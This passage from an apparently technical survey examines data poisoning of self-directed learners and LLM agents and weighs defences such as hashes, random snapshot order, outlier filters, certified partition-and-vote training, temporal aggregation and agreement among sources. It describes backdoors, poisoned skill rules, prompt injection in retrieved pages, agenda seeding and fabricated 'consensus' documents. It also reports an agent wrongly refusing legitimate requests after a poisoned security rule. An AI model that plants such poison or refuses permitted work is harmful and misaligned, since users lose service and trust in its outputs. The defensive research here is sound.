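A planted rule can be stored and still have no effect. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into four stages: the system writes the rule into a skill, the agent loads that skill, the agent follows the rule, and the rule has the intended effect. The baseline attack, which revised poisoned tasks according to overall success, had an average success rate of 28.8% and failed completely in three of eight settings. In one case, a revision raised the rate at which the rule entered the skills from 40% to 80%,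 but the agent then never loaded the skill that contained it. Lin and colleagues report much better results when the attacker diagnoses which stage failed.

A system can also generalise too broadly from a genuine attack. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested software that monitors an agent and writes a new security rule whenever something harmful happens. They planted one instruction that tricked the agent into adding an outsider to a private channel. The software identified the harm but wrote a rule so broad that the agent also began refusing legitimate requests to add people.

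Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests of this kind. Afterwards, it completed 18 of 50 (36%) in one set of runs and 52% in another. A single episode caused this drop, and repeating it had no further effect. Three newer models ignored the planted instruction, so the defence had nothing to learn from.

Noor and Jiang also found this problem without an attacker. The defence sometimes mistook ordinary but sensitive actions for harmful ones, wrote rules against them, and later blocked similar requests. Like NELL's drift, this shows that a loop can amplify its own mistakes, so an operator who finds a growing error can't assume that someone planted it.

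### What works against amplification

Clean data can limit an attack only if it counteracts what the attacker is teaching. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, every clean point pulls the centroid back towards its original position, but text that never mentions a backdoor's trigger has no such effect on the backdoor. Against a false claim, ten pages that give the correct answer may help more than a thousand on unrelated subjects.

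A learner can also make its selection less predictable. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) describes attacks that flood an active learner with uncertain examples, and finds that a mixed strategy, which doesn't always pick the most uncertain item, defeats them without a significant loss of accuracy or efficiency. Mixing is less effective at reducing the number of poisoned items. In the earlier example, where selection raised the poison rate from 0.1% to 2%, choosing half of the training data at random would still leave about 1%. Mixed selection may therefore protect general accuracy better than it protects against a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples.

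Rejecting any batch that lowers the model's test scores has the same weakness, because the Double-Cross model would have passed a test on normal pictures. A check that measures the damage directly can work better, as the false-alarm limit does for the centroid detector.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken planted behaviour, though not reliably, and a self-directed learner benefits only if its later data is clean. Noor and Jiang observed a similar effect in stored rules. The excessive refusals became less frequent as the agent handled more legitimate requests, but the defence never deleted the bad rule.

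## Defences built for fixed datasets, and which of their assumptions fail

Most defences against poisoning are designed for a dataset that has already been collected. Someone has seen the original content, the number of items is fixed, and training the model doesn't affect what the dataset contains. The defences Carlini and colleagues propose also require the people who publish the index, take the snapshots and write the download software to be honest. A self-directed learner does most of these jobs itself, and it is also the system the attacker is trying to mislead.

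### Cryptographic hashes

Cryptographic hashes are the standard defence against split-view poisoning. When the maintainer of an index dataset first collects an item, they compute its hash with a function such as SHA-256 and publish it alongside the item's address and caption. A user who later downloads from that address hashes the file they receive and discards it if the two hashes differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who buys an expired domain can make its images drop out of the dataset but can't replace them.

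Hash checks work only if people use them. Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes of their images, and neither came with an official download program. Among the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, only one could verify the hashes, and PubFig's did so in a separate script that users had to run themselves. LAION-5B also came with hashes, but its makers had computed them from the text of each image's address and caption, so they would not reveal a changed image.

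After the team contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program, to check downloaded images against these hashes. But nobody had kept the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. Checking against them would protect users from changes made after that download, but not from any an attacker had already made.

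The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the check would keep a third of the dataset. The other 1.8 million online images had changed, perhaps only because a website had resized or recompressed them, and the team's search for attacks on CC-3M had found nothing malicious.

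A perceptual hash gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike, so it tolerates resizing and recompression. COYO-700M includes hashes of this type, which would allow many harmless images to be kept, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its fingerprint matches the original's. A similarity check for text would be easier to evade. In the water-filter example, deleting "not" from "does not remove lead" changes only one word in a long review. Most genuine corrections change more than that, so a check that accepts them would also accept the poisoned review.

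### Why a newly found page has no trusted hash

A matching hash shows that two people received the same file, but not that the file was harmless. Hashes protect an index dataset only if the maintainer collected the original before any attack. A self-directed learner often finds pages that nobody has vetted, so it has no trusted hash to compare them with. It could compute its own hash when it first reads a page, but if the attacker had already poisoned the page, a later match would only show that the page hadn't changed.

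Hashes remain useful for the parts of a learner's data that somebody else has already checked. An agent that downloads LAION-400M can verify the images against their hashes, and one that loads a dataset by name can specify a version. But a hash check conflicts with the purpose of a learner that returns to a page for the latest information, because it rejects every change, including corrections.

### Copying in random order

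To make frontrunning harder, Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order. An attacker could then no longer calculate when the dump would reach a particular article. Suppose a bad edit stays up for Δ hours, and the software copies the article at a random moment in a period of L hours. The edit enters the snapshot only if that moment falls within those Δ hours, which has a probability of Δ/L. The team takes 2.5 hours as the average time before editors undo vandalism and 24 hours as the copying period:

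1 − Δ/L = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 89.6%

The paper gives this as 89.5%. Spreading the copying over a week would raise it to 98.5%.

These calculations assume every edit lasts for the average time, but the reversion times reported earlier range from minutes to more than a day. Depending on how those times are distributed, an edit made at the start of the 24 hours would have an 11% to 33% chance of entering the snapshot. The protection could therefore be from 67% to 89%, which makes the published figure slightly optimistic.

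The 10% of edits that get through this defence are more fairly compared with the 32% that last more than an hour, since the attacker can predict the copying time to within about an hour. On that basis, random order might cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds. The team's estimate that 6.5% of edits reach the ordinary dump is a less fair baseline because it is deliberately low, counting doubtful cases as failures.

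An attacker can regain some of the advantage by using several accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it. If each version lasted 2.5 hours and the attacker restored the edit three times, the edit would be up for 10 of the 24 hours and have a 42% chance of entering the snapshot.

### Holding each copy back

The second proposal is to copy each article, hold the copy for a fixed period, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators have made in the meantime. Only trusted moderators' changes count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. Both percentages leave out bad edits that nobody ever undoes.

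Copying articles in random order and holding edits before a dump both depend on a curator who can recognise the bad edit. If nobody notices a false number in an article for six months, every dump made in that time will include it, whatever order the articles are copied in, and a one-day wait won't remove it. An attacker can choose a quiet article or a language with few moderators, where edits last longer than average. Carlini and colleagues also mention changes that look valid to a human reader but affect what a model learns.

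A self-directed learner reading a wiki or a busy forum can benefit from storing the page, returning a day later and dropping any passage that has disappeared. But most web pages have no independent moderators, and if the attacker owns the page, nobody will correct it during the wait. Reading pages in random order would add little if attackers already can't predict the learner's schedule.

### Human review

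People can check a fixed dataset once, and everyone who uses it afterwards benefits. Researchers have relied on ImageNet's labels for years. Internet Explorer, however, downloads over a million images in a single run of 30 to 40 hours. At five seconds per image, checking a million would take about 1,400 hours, so roughly 35 to 46 people would have to work without a break to keep up. The next run would produce a different collection, which would have to be checked too.

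Reviewers could instead check a random sample, but if 0.01% of items are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing a poisoned item. Even if it does, the reviewer has to recognise the item, which is hard in an attack like Double-Cross, where the labels are correct.

### Outlier filtering

Automatic filters can inspect every item. NIST explains that these methods rely on poisoned examples being different from ordinary ones, and describes several ways to look for the difference:

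- **Testing each item's effect.** A method called Region of Non-Interest adds one example at a time and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls.
- **Voting.** Several models, each trained on part of the data, judge whether an example is normal.
- **Clustering.** A trained model converts the examples into its internal representation, where poisoned ones may form a separate group.

The first method is impractical for a large dataset, since testing 10,000 examples in the simplest way means training the model 10,000 times. It would also miss most backdoors, because they hardly affect average accuracy.

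According to NIST, filtering for backdoors works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against attacks designed to be hard to notice. This is a serious weakness if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, as in the experiments with 250. NIST also cites tests on malware classifiers in which two well-known filters failed to detect poisoned examples with correct labels. It cites a more fundamental result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if a product code always appears next to the same warning, a filter can't tell from the text alone whether an attacker or the manufacturer put it there.

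Continued collection adds another problem, because the filter relies on a stable definition of normal data. A filter trained on last year's data will classify the first genuine page about a new product as unusual. If the filter rejects the page, the learner can't keep up with changes in the subject. If the operator retrains the filter on recent data, an attacker can try to shift what it accepts gradually, as in the earlier attacks on network detectors.

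*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examined four standard defences for models that learn from data as it arrives. It found that the defences resist rapid poisoning under some conditions and allow it under others. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was. *PACOL* (2023) notes that poisoning of continual learners, which learn a series of tasks one after another, has received much less attention than poisoning of fixed datasets.

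### Partition-and-vote training

Filters offer no guarantee, because a new attack may look different from those the designer expected. Certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer to a particular input won't change unless the attacker adds or removes more than a certain number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method that works as follows:

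1. A fixed rule, computed from the example itself, assigns each training example to one of k groups. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k.
2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each group.
3. To classify a new input, all k models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one group and so affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Leaving aside a small correction for ties, the result can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is at most

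ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. Even if all the models agree, ρ can't exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many models. But each model then trains on fewer examples and makes more mistakes.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

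| Dataset | Training images | Models (k) | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, nine images are about 0.02% of the training set, and even this protection comes with an accuracy of only 70%. Using 250 models instead of 50 worsened both accuracy and the typical guarantee, because the individual models were too weak to agree. However, the guarantees are pessimistic because they assume that one planted example is always enough to change a model's vote.

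Levine and Feizi obtained much larger numbers by assuming that the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn from all the images, and on CIFAR-10 the method tolerated up to 392 changed labels with 89% accuracy. This assumption fails for a learner that collects images from the web, because an attacker may have supplied some of them.

The main method also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that improves the guarantees by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that both versions are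 already within a constant factor of the best possible protection if they use the most data-efficient training method.

### How the guarantee runs out

Suppose a learner collects 10,200 documents about water filters and divides them among 51 models, so that each trains on about 200. When asked whether filter B removes lead, 35 models correctly answer no and 16 answer yes. The gap is 19 votes, so ρ = ⌊19/2⌋ = 9. If nine planted documents each land in a different group, the vote is at worst 26 to 25, which is still correct. A tenth could change the vote to 25 to 26.

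Now suppose the learner collects another 10,200 documents in each round, adds them to the same 51 groups and retrains. The attacker supplies three of the new documents in every round. For simplicity, assume that the clean documents alone would always produce a vote of 35 to 16.

| Round | Documents collected | Planted documents | Poison rate (documents) | Worst-case vote, no to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
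| 1 | 10,200 | 3 | 0.03% | 32–19 |
| 2 | 20,400 | 6 | 0.03% | 29–22 |
| 3 | 30,600 | 9 | 0.03% | 26–25 |
| 4 | 40,800 | 12 | 0.03% | 23–28 |

The guarantee stops holding in round 4, even though the poison rate has not risen, because the guarantee depends on the number of planted documents, not their share of the data. More clean data may make the models more accurate and widen the gap. But even if all 51 models gave the correct answer, the guarantee would cover only 25 planted documents, and the attacker would pass that number in round 9.

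The operator could instead train 51 new models in each round and keep the old ones. If the votes stayed in proportion, the 204 models in round 4 would split 140 to 64, and the guarantee would cover 37 or 38 planted documents, depending on how the system breaks ties, which is well above the attacker's 12. But each model would still learn from only 200 documents, so the operator would lose much of the benefit of collecting more data, and the system would have to run 204 models to answer one question.

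Feedback creates a more basic problem, because one planted document can change what a collection loop gathers next. The guarantee covers the total difference between the training sets with and without the attacker, and in a fixed dataset the planted documents account for all of it. Suppose that in a collection loop, one planted document changes the next search and leads the learner to read 20 pages it would otherwise have missed and miss 20 it would have read. The two training sets then differ by 41 documents, including the planted one, which is more than the maximum guarantee for 51 models covers.

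The models also have to be separate. ALAS starts each round from the model that the last round produced, so 51 copies of a poisoned model could all give the same false answer even if each trained on a different group. A research agent may also turn one false page into several questions and answers, which the rule would place in different groups.

Some researchers are developing guarantees for learners that keep receiving data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses attackers who adapt their poison as they watch a model learn. It notes that even the closest earlier work on certified defences assumed that the attacker poisons a fixed dataset all at once. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that compares tasks with one another, and proves that learning converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total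 number of tasks. An attacker whose page stays in a learner's collection might break this condition by affecting every round.

### What the 2025 official guidance advises

The most specific official advice on these attacks is in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It largely adopts the proposals of Carlini and colleagues, and gives different advice for each type of web data:

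- **Index datasets.** Curators should publish a hash of every item, and users should discard anything that doesn't match. Curators should also download the data again from time to time, and remove or flag items that have changed.
- **Snapshots of sites that the public can edit.** Publishers should randomise the copying order, or freeze the content long enough for moderators to review it. Users should accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.
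- **Web-crawled data.** Users should look for agreement among sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. Organisations that can't check the data properly should not use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented".

A self-directed learner mostly collects crawled web pages, the type of data the guidance helps with least. The guidance acknowledges that these pages have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. It also calls filtering out malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" and says it can't yet prescribe exact methods. Taken literally, its advice would rule out a learner that trains on whatever it finds with little checking.

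Some of the guidance's general advice suits a learner that keeps collecting data, such as cleaning the data before every training run and storing it in a signed database that users can only add to. If the database fails its integrity check, the operator should stop the training run. The signatures and integrity check protect stored data from tampering, but they don't detect pages that were already false when the learner collected them. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. That might weaken a false claim that the new data contradicts, but probably not a backdoor.

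NSA and its partners say that gradual changes in a model are more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data, and abrupt ones from an attack. This rule of thumb may hold for most attackers, but one who knew it could mislead an operator by adding poison slowly, as in the attacks on network detectors.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy also recommends publishing and checking hashes, and warns that finding poison in a large training set "may be very difficult". It suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that a compromised model can do less harm. It describes poison forensics, which traces a discovered attack back to the training examples that caused it. This tracing would be much harder if the learner deleted its old data.

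The real attacks that NIST lists all relied on systems continuing to train on new data while in use. One targeted the chatbot Tay. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In a third, attackers submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to make it misclassify them.

### Which assumptions hold

| Defence | What it assumes | Does this hold for a self-directed learner? |
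|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | Someone trustworthy collected a harmless original, and genuine content rarely changes | Only for published datasets with hashes or fixed versions. Not for newly found pages or pages that the learner revisits for updates |
| Perceptual hashes | A harmful change looks different from a harmless one | No, and it doesn't hold for fixed datasets either |
| Random copying order | The attacker controls the page only briefly | On moderated pages, but not on pages the attacker owns |
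| Holding period | Moderators find the bad edit during the wait, and users can accept the delay | Sometimes on moderated pages, at the cost of less current data. Not elsewhere |
| Human review | People can check everything once, and it then stays the same | No. Reviewers can check only samples or a few important sources |
| Outlier filtering | Poison looks unusual, and what counts as normal is stable | Rarely, because genuine new material also looks unusual and well-written false pages may not |
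| Partition-and-vote training | The attacker changes a limited number of examples and does not affect the rest of the collection | Not for long if poison accumulates, and not at all if planted items steer later searches |

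## Defences for a learner that keeps collecting

A self-directed learner has no trusted original to compare a new page with. Its designers must rely on other evidence, such as the page's content when the learner read it, who runs the site, how long a claim has lasted and whether other sources agree. Researchers have tested some of these checks on search agents, but none of the studies discussed here tested them on a system that chooses its own training data.

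### Archiving what the learner reads

The learner can save the exact file each server sends, along with the address and time, and train only from the saved files. Anyone who later takes over a site then cannot change what the learner has already collected. Reviewers can also open the saved files to see what the learner received, even if the site uses cloaking.

An archive doesn't protect against poison that was already on a page when the learner first read it. As with frontrunning, it can also preserve a bad edit after moderators remove it. The learner therefore has to fetch important pages again, keep both versions, and put the new one through every check it would apply to a new page. When a claim disappears from a page, the learner can set aside the training examples that depend on that claim. It shouldn't do this automatically if the site has a new owner, who could delete true claims so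 that the learner stops training on them.

The storage an archive needs depends on how much the learner reads. LAION-5B's images would take up several hundred terabytes, or very roughly 60 to 100 kilobytes each. At that size, the million images from one run of Internet Explorer would take up about 100 gigabytes, which a desktop machine can easily store. An operator may also have to delete copyrighted or personal material from the archive, which leaves gaps in the record.

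### Checking for a new owner

Domain registration records usually show when the current registration began. The learner can compare that date with the dates of whatever made the site seem trustworthy, such as links from other sites or a place on an approved list. If the registration is more recent, the site may have changed hands, and the learner should treat it as an unknown site. In the beekeeping example, this check would flag the site on the first visit, because the university's link is older than the buyer's registration.

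Checking a domain's registration date misses several kinds of attack. The original date usually stays in place when an owner sells the domain before it lapses. The registration record also looks normal if an attacker breaks into the site, posts a comment on it, or has owned it all along. Storage buckets have no such record, so the check can't be used on them.

Checking domain registrations for a change of owner produces false alarms when an owner briefly lets a registration lapse, as happened with two domains in CC-3M. A false alarm does little harm if the learner only withdraws the trust the site had built up, rather than banning it. The check also takes few lookups relative to the size of the dataset, because the learner needs only one per domain, and LAION-400M averaged about 73 images per domain.

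### Separating comments from the page, and comparing copies

Ownership records don't help when an outsider writes on someone else's site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which estimated how often planted comments reach training data, proposes three changes to the software that prepares web pages:

- **Treat comments separately.** The software could remove comments before it extracts the page's text, or apply stricter filters to them, for example on quality or age.
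- **Filter by provenance.** It could flag pages that let people post without an account, or give them less weight.
- **Compare crawls.** It could flag a page as riskier if new user-written text has appeared since the last crawl.

Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these defences. Removing comments would block the route they measured, and it may be fairly easy, since 85.2% of the pages with comments used the same publishing software, WordPress. But the learner would also lose the corrections that readers post under a wrong article. On wikis and forums, users write the main text, so there is no separate comment section to remove.

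Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested a stricter version of this idea on agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. In three open systems, 17% to 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. When the team excluded all such pages, their attack stopped working but the reports got worse. Simple anomaly detectors, applied to the retrieved text or the finished report, didn't reliably find the poison.

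Comparing copies could help with expired domains as well as comments. A learner that has never visited a site can look for an older copy in a public archive such as Common Crawl. For the beekeeping site, the comparison would show which article the buyer had changed. It wouldn't show whether the change was a lie or a correction, and it isn't possible for a new page, which has no older copy.

### Waiting before training

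A learner can also hold new pages for a while and then train only on the content that is still online. The delay gives moderators time to undo bad edits, and it gives other sites time to publish on a new subject, which may fill a data void.

The best waiting period depends on the cost of being out of date. Suppose a share b of the new claims on a wiki are bad edits that somebody will eventually undo, and a share S(w) of those are still there after a wait of w days. Let H be the harm from training on one bad edit, and c the cost of learning one claim a day late. The expected loss per claim is then

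b·H·S(w) + c·w

In the earlier Wikipedia figures, 32% of bad edits that editors undid lasted more than an hour, and 10% lasted more than a day. Waiting a day instead of an hour therefore reduces the first term by 0.22·b·H and adds about 0.96·c to the second. If 1% of claims are bad edits, the longer wait is worthwhile when training on a bad edit does more than about 440 times as much harm as learning a claim one day late. A learner that gives medical advice might easily meet this condition, but one that follows football results probably wouldn't.

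Like the holding period for snapshots, waiting does little about bad edits that nobody notices or pages the attacker owns.

How quickly information goes out of date also varies by subject. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained models to predict which section of the news site HuffPost a headline came from. When they trained on the latest twelve months of headlines instead of just the latest month, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news but rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel. Both training sets included the latest month, so this shows the effect of adding old material, not of delaying new material. Many sections were active in only some months, so changes in the site's labels may explain part of the drop. Still, the results suggest that one waiting period won't suit every subject.

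An operator that delays training on new pages can make the delay less of a drawback by letting the system look those pages up to answer questions. A false page can still mislead users during the delay, but the system stops repeating the false information once somebody corrects the page.

### Agreement among independent sources

The learner can also require several sources to support a claim. Suppose it reads five independent sources and accepts what at least three of them say. If an attacker controls each source with probability p, the chance that the attacker has a majority is

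P = 10·p³·(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴·(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.1, this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. The table gives results for other values of p and for a majority of nine.

| Chance that the attacker controls a source | Attacker has a majority of 5 | Attacker has a majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reading more sources helps only while the attacker controls less than half of them. Above that, it makes an attacker's majority more likely.

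The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent, but websites often copy each other. If three of the five pages repeat the same press release, whoever wrote the release decides the vote. With p = 0.1, the chance of a poisoned majority rises from 0.9% to 10%. If only two pages share an origin, the chance is about 2.8%.

An attacker can also make a claim look independently confirmed by publishing it on several sites under different names. In a data void, where few other pages cover the topic, a few such sites can form a majority. The learner can look for shared wording, shared owners or sites that appeared at the same time, but the attacker can easily reword pages with a language model and buy expired domains with different histories. Counting the original pieces of evidence, such as separate laboratory tests, is safer than counting the pages that report them, but it takes more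 work, and the attacker can invent laboratory tests too.

Even unpoisoned search results can be less diverse than they look. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the same few pages kept appearing. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. The team simulated adding as few as 13 words to the search extract of one such page. The search engine returned the altered extract in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the product the text promoted. Multiplying the two ranges gives a mention in roughly 22% to 39% of all runs.

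A learner that writes a training example from each search could repeat one page's claim many times and treat the repetition as confirmation. Limiting how many training examples any one page or site can supply would reduce this risk. An attacker would then need more sites, but the learner would get fewer examples from the best sources.

### How well agreement works against attacks

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) presents a more careful way to find agreement among search results. A language model first answers the question separately from each page. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and uses only those pages for the final answer. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.

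If the second model never makes a mistake and the attacker controls fewer than half the pages, the method keeps exactly the honest pages. Shen and colleagues also prove that if the model makes a limited number of mistakes and the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages, the chance of keeping a poisoned page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about recent news when one of ten pages contained a prompt injection. RobustRAG is the older defence that also examines pages separately.

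| Defence | No attack | Top-ranked page attacked | Lowest-ranked page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages that contained false claims instead of instructions. A larger version of the method still worked reasonably well when they corrupted 40% of 50 pages, although these were the lowest-ranked pages. A method for resolving conflicts can also do worse than no defence if its designers didn't have attackers in mind. With a small Llama model, AstuteRAG fell from 66% to 3% when the top-ranked page was poisoned, while the same model without a defence scored 48%.

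With ten pages, ReliabilityRAG needs eleven calls to the language model instead of one, as well as 45 comparisons. The delay is probably less of a problem for a self-directed learner than for a search engine, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

A data void, where few or no honest pages answer a question, poses a more serious problem. The team's system discards pages that don't answer the question before it compares answers. Suppose the learner asks whether a new filter releases plastic particles, and only the attacker's page addresses the question. The system discards the nine honest pages and keeps the poisoned one, because nothing contradicts it. The system's preference for higher-ranked pages also helps an attacker who has bought a domain with a good search rank.

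The learner could instead accept a fact only if a majority of all the pages it reads state it, but it would then miss many new facts. If each page on a subject has a 30% chance of mentioning a new discovery, the chance that at least three out of five mention it is only 16%. A system like ALAS, which exists to learn recent facts, would reject most of them or have to wait until more pages covered them.

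Attackers can also target the agreement rule. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an attacking model revised its strategies after each failure. One strategy began as planting contradictory stories to confuse the agent, and later became a plan for several linked fake documents that all supported the same false fact. The model's output used the term "consensus illusion" for the intended effect.

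Warning the agents about the attacker's current strategies reduced how often they accepted forged pages. Averaged over all models and question sets, the rate fell from 51% to 24% for AuthChain, the older attack that doesn't adapt, and from 27% to 17% for the adaptive attack in the first round. After two more rounds of adaptation on both sides, the rate for agents with up-to-date warnings was still 17%.

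### Protecting the search plan

Checking whether claims are true doesn't stop an attacker from changing which questions the learner asks. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested an attack they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a measure of quality that favours their own product and presents it on a web page, without giving the agent any instructions. An agent that adopts this measure may then use it to research and compare products.

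In 3,520 simulated research runs, the attacker's product came first in 16% to 28% of reports. With the same budget, prompt injection and rewriting pages to appeal to AI search engines had almost no effect. Luo and colleagues also tested several defences:

- **Detecting injected instructions** failed, because the page contained none.
- **Tying searches to the user's original question** also failed.
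- **Prompting the agent to verify what it read** reduced the attack's success, but made the reports clearly less useful.
- **Provenance tagging**, the team's own proposal, kept the reports useful, but an attacker could bypass it by planting the bait on several sites.

A self-directed learner may be harder to protect than a system answering a user's question, because its goal is often broader and allows more changes of direction. One precaution is to record which page suggested each new search term, and to limit terms from any single site to a small share of searches. No experiment discussed here tested this precaution.

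### Testing each batch before accepting it

Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2008 that a spam filter should reject training emails that make it less accurate. A learner can do the same with batches of data by training a copy of the model on each new batch and keeping the copy only if its test scores do not fall. ALAS already has a rule of this kind.

Such a test can catch a batch that damages the model in general. To catch false claims as well, the learner must not write the test from the pages it has just collected. ALAS appears to write its test from those pages.

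The test also has to be large enough to distinguish real improvement from chance. ALAS requires an improvement of at least one percentage point, but on a test of 50 questions, as in one of Atreja's experiments, each question is worth two points. At 90% accuracy, chance alone would typically change the score by about four points, so the rule would accept some harmful batches and reject some good ones.

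Even a very large test can miss a backdoor if the testers don't know its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random string of ten lower-case letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about a one in 140 million chance of finding it. A trigger that occurs in ordinary requests is easier to find by chance, but the tester would still have to recognise the response as harmful.

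Batch tests can work much better when the designer knows what kind of damage to expect. Noor and Jiang designed one for the overly broad security rules described earlier. Before the system stores a new rule, another model writes eight legitimate requests of the same type. If the rule would block them, or doesn't distinguish a user's own requests from those in outside text, the system can try up to twice to narrow it.

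This check raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 52% to 88% for one agent and from 44% to 60% for another. A simpler method, which showed the rule-writing model a similar but harmless case, reached 82% and 72%. Neither method weakened protection against the original attack. Both were applied to written rules for an agent, but a learner could use the same approach to check whether a batch of training data about one product had changed its answers about similar products.

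### Guarantees based on time

Partition-and-vote methods can guarantee an answer against a limited number of planted documents, but a patient attacker can exceed any fixed number. Wang and Feizi propose limiting the attacker's time instead. They describe an attack by two measures:

- **Earliness** is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, or t_end − t_first + 1.
- **Duration** is how long the attack lasted, or t_last − t_first + 1.

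Here t_first and t_last are the dates of the earliest and latest items that the attacker added or removed. If an attack runs from March to May and collection ends in December, its earliness is ten months and its duration is three.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that trains a new model in each period on data from the last n periods and has the latest k models vote on every answer. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the τ newest models, however many documents the attacker planted. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models.

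Suppose a learner trains one model a month on that month's data, keeps 24 of them, and answers by majority vote. Without an attack, 22 models correctly answer that filter B does not remove lead, and the two oldest are wrong. If an attack began nine months ago and changed the nine newest models, the vote is still 13 to 11 for the correct answer. After ten months the vote is tied, and after eleven the wrong answer wins. If each model had trained on three months of data instead of one, an attack that lasted nine months could change eleven models, enough to make the wrong answer win.

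Wang and Feizi tested the method on 91,329 HuffPost headlines. With 24 models and one month of data per model, it guaranteed the correct answer for a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. It lost little accuracy, but the task was hard, and even the best ordinary model scored only 54.1%.

The method's delay protects the learner from false claims, but it also makes the learner slow to learn that a fact has changed. If the manufacturer redesigned filter B so that it did remove lead, the 24 models would need 13 monthly updates before a majority gave the new answer.

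The guarantee also requires dates that the attacker can't set. The owner of a page can put any publication date on it, so a learner should use the time it first fetched the page. Wang and Feizi's definition allows this.

A limit on earliness works better in a collection loop than a limit on document count or duration, because it already assumes that everything collected since the attack began could be poisoned. Steering the learner's later searches therefore gives the attacker nothing extra. One planted page can change every later search, which breaks a guarantee that counts documents. It also breaks a limit on duration, because the learner's choices may stay distorted after the attacker stops. The advantage of limiting earliness follows from the definitions, but the experiment didn't test it because the headlines arrived in a fixed order. It also holds only if the learner trains each month's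 model separately, which ALAS doesn't do.

### Lineage records and rollback

Some poison will get past all of these checks, so the operator also needs a way to undo the damage. Deleting the bad page is not enough, because the learner may have written training examples from it, searched for terms it mentioned, and trained on what those searches returned.

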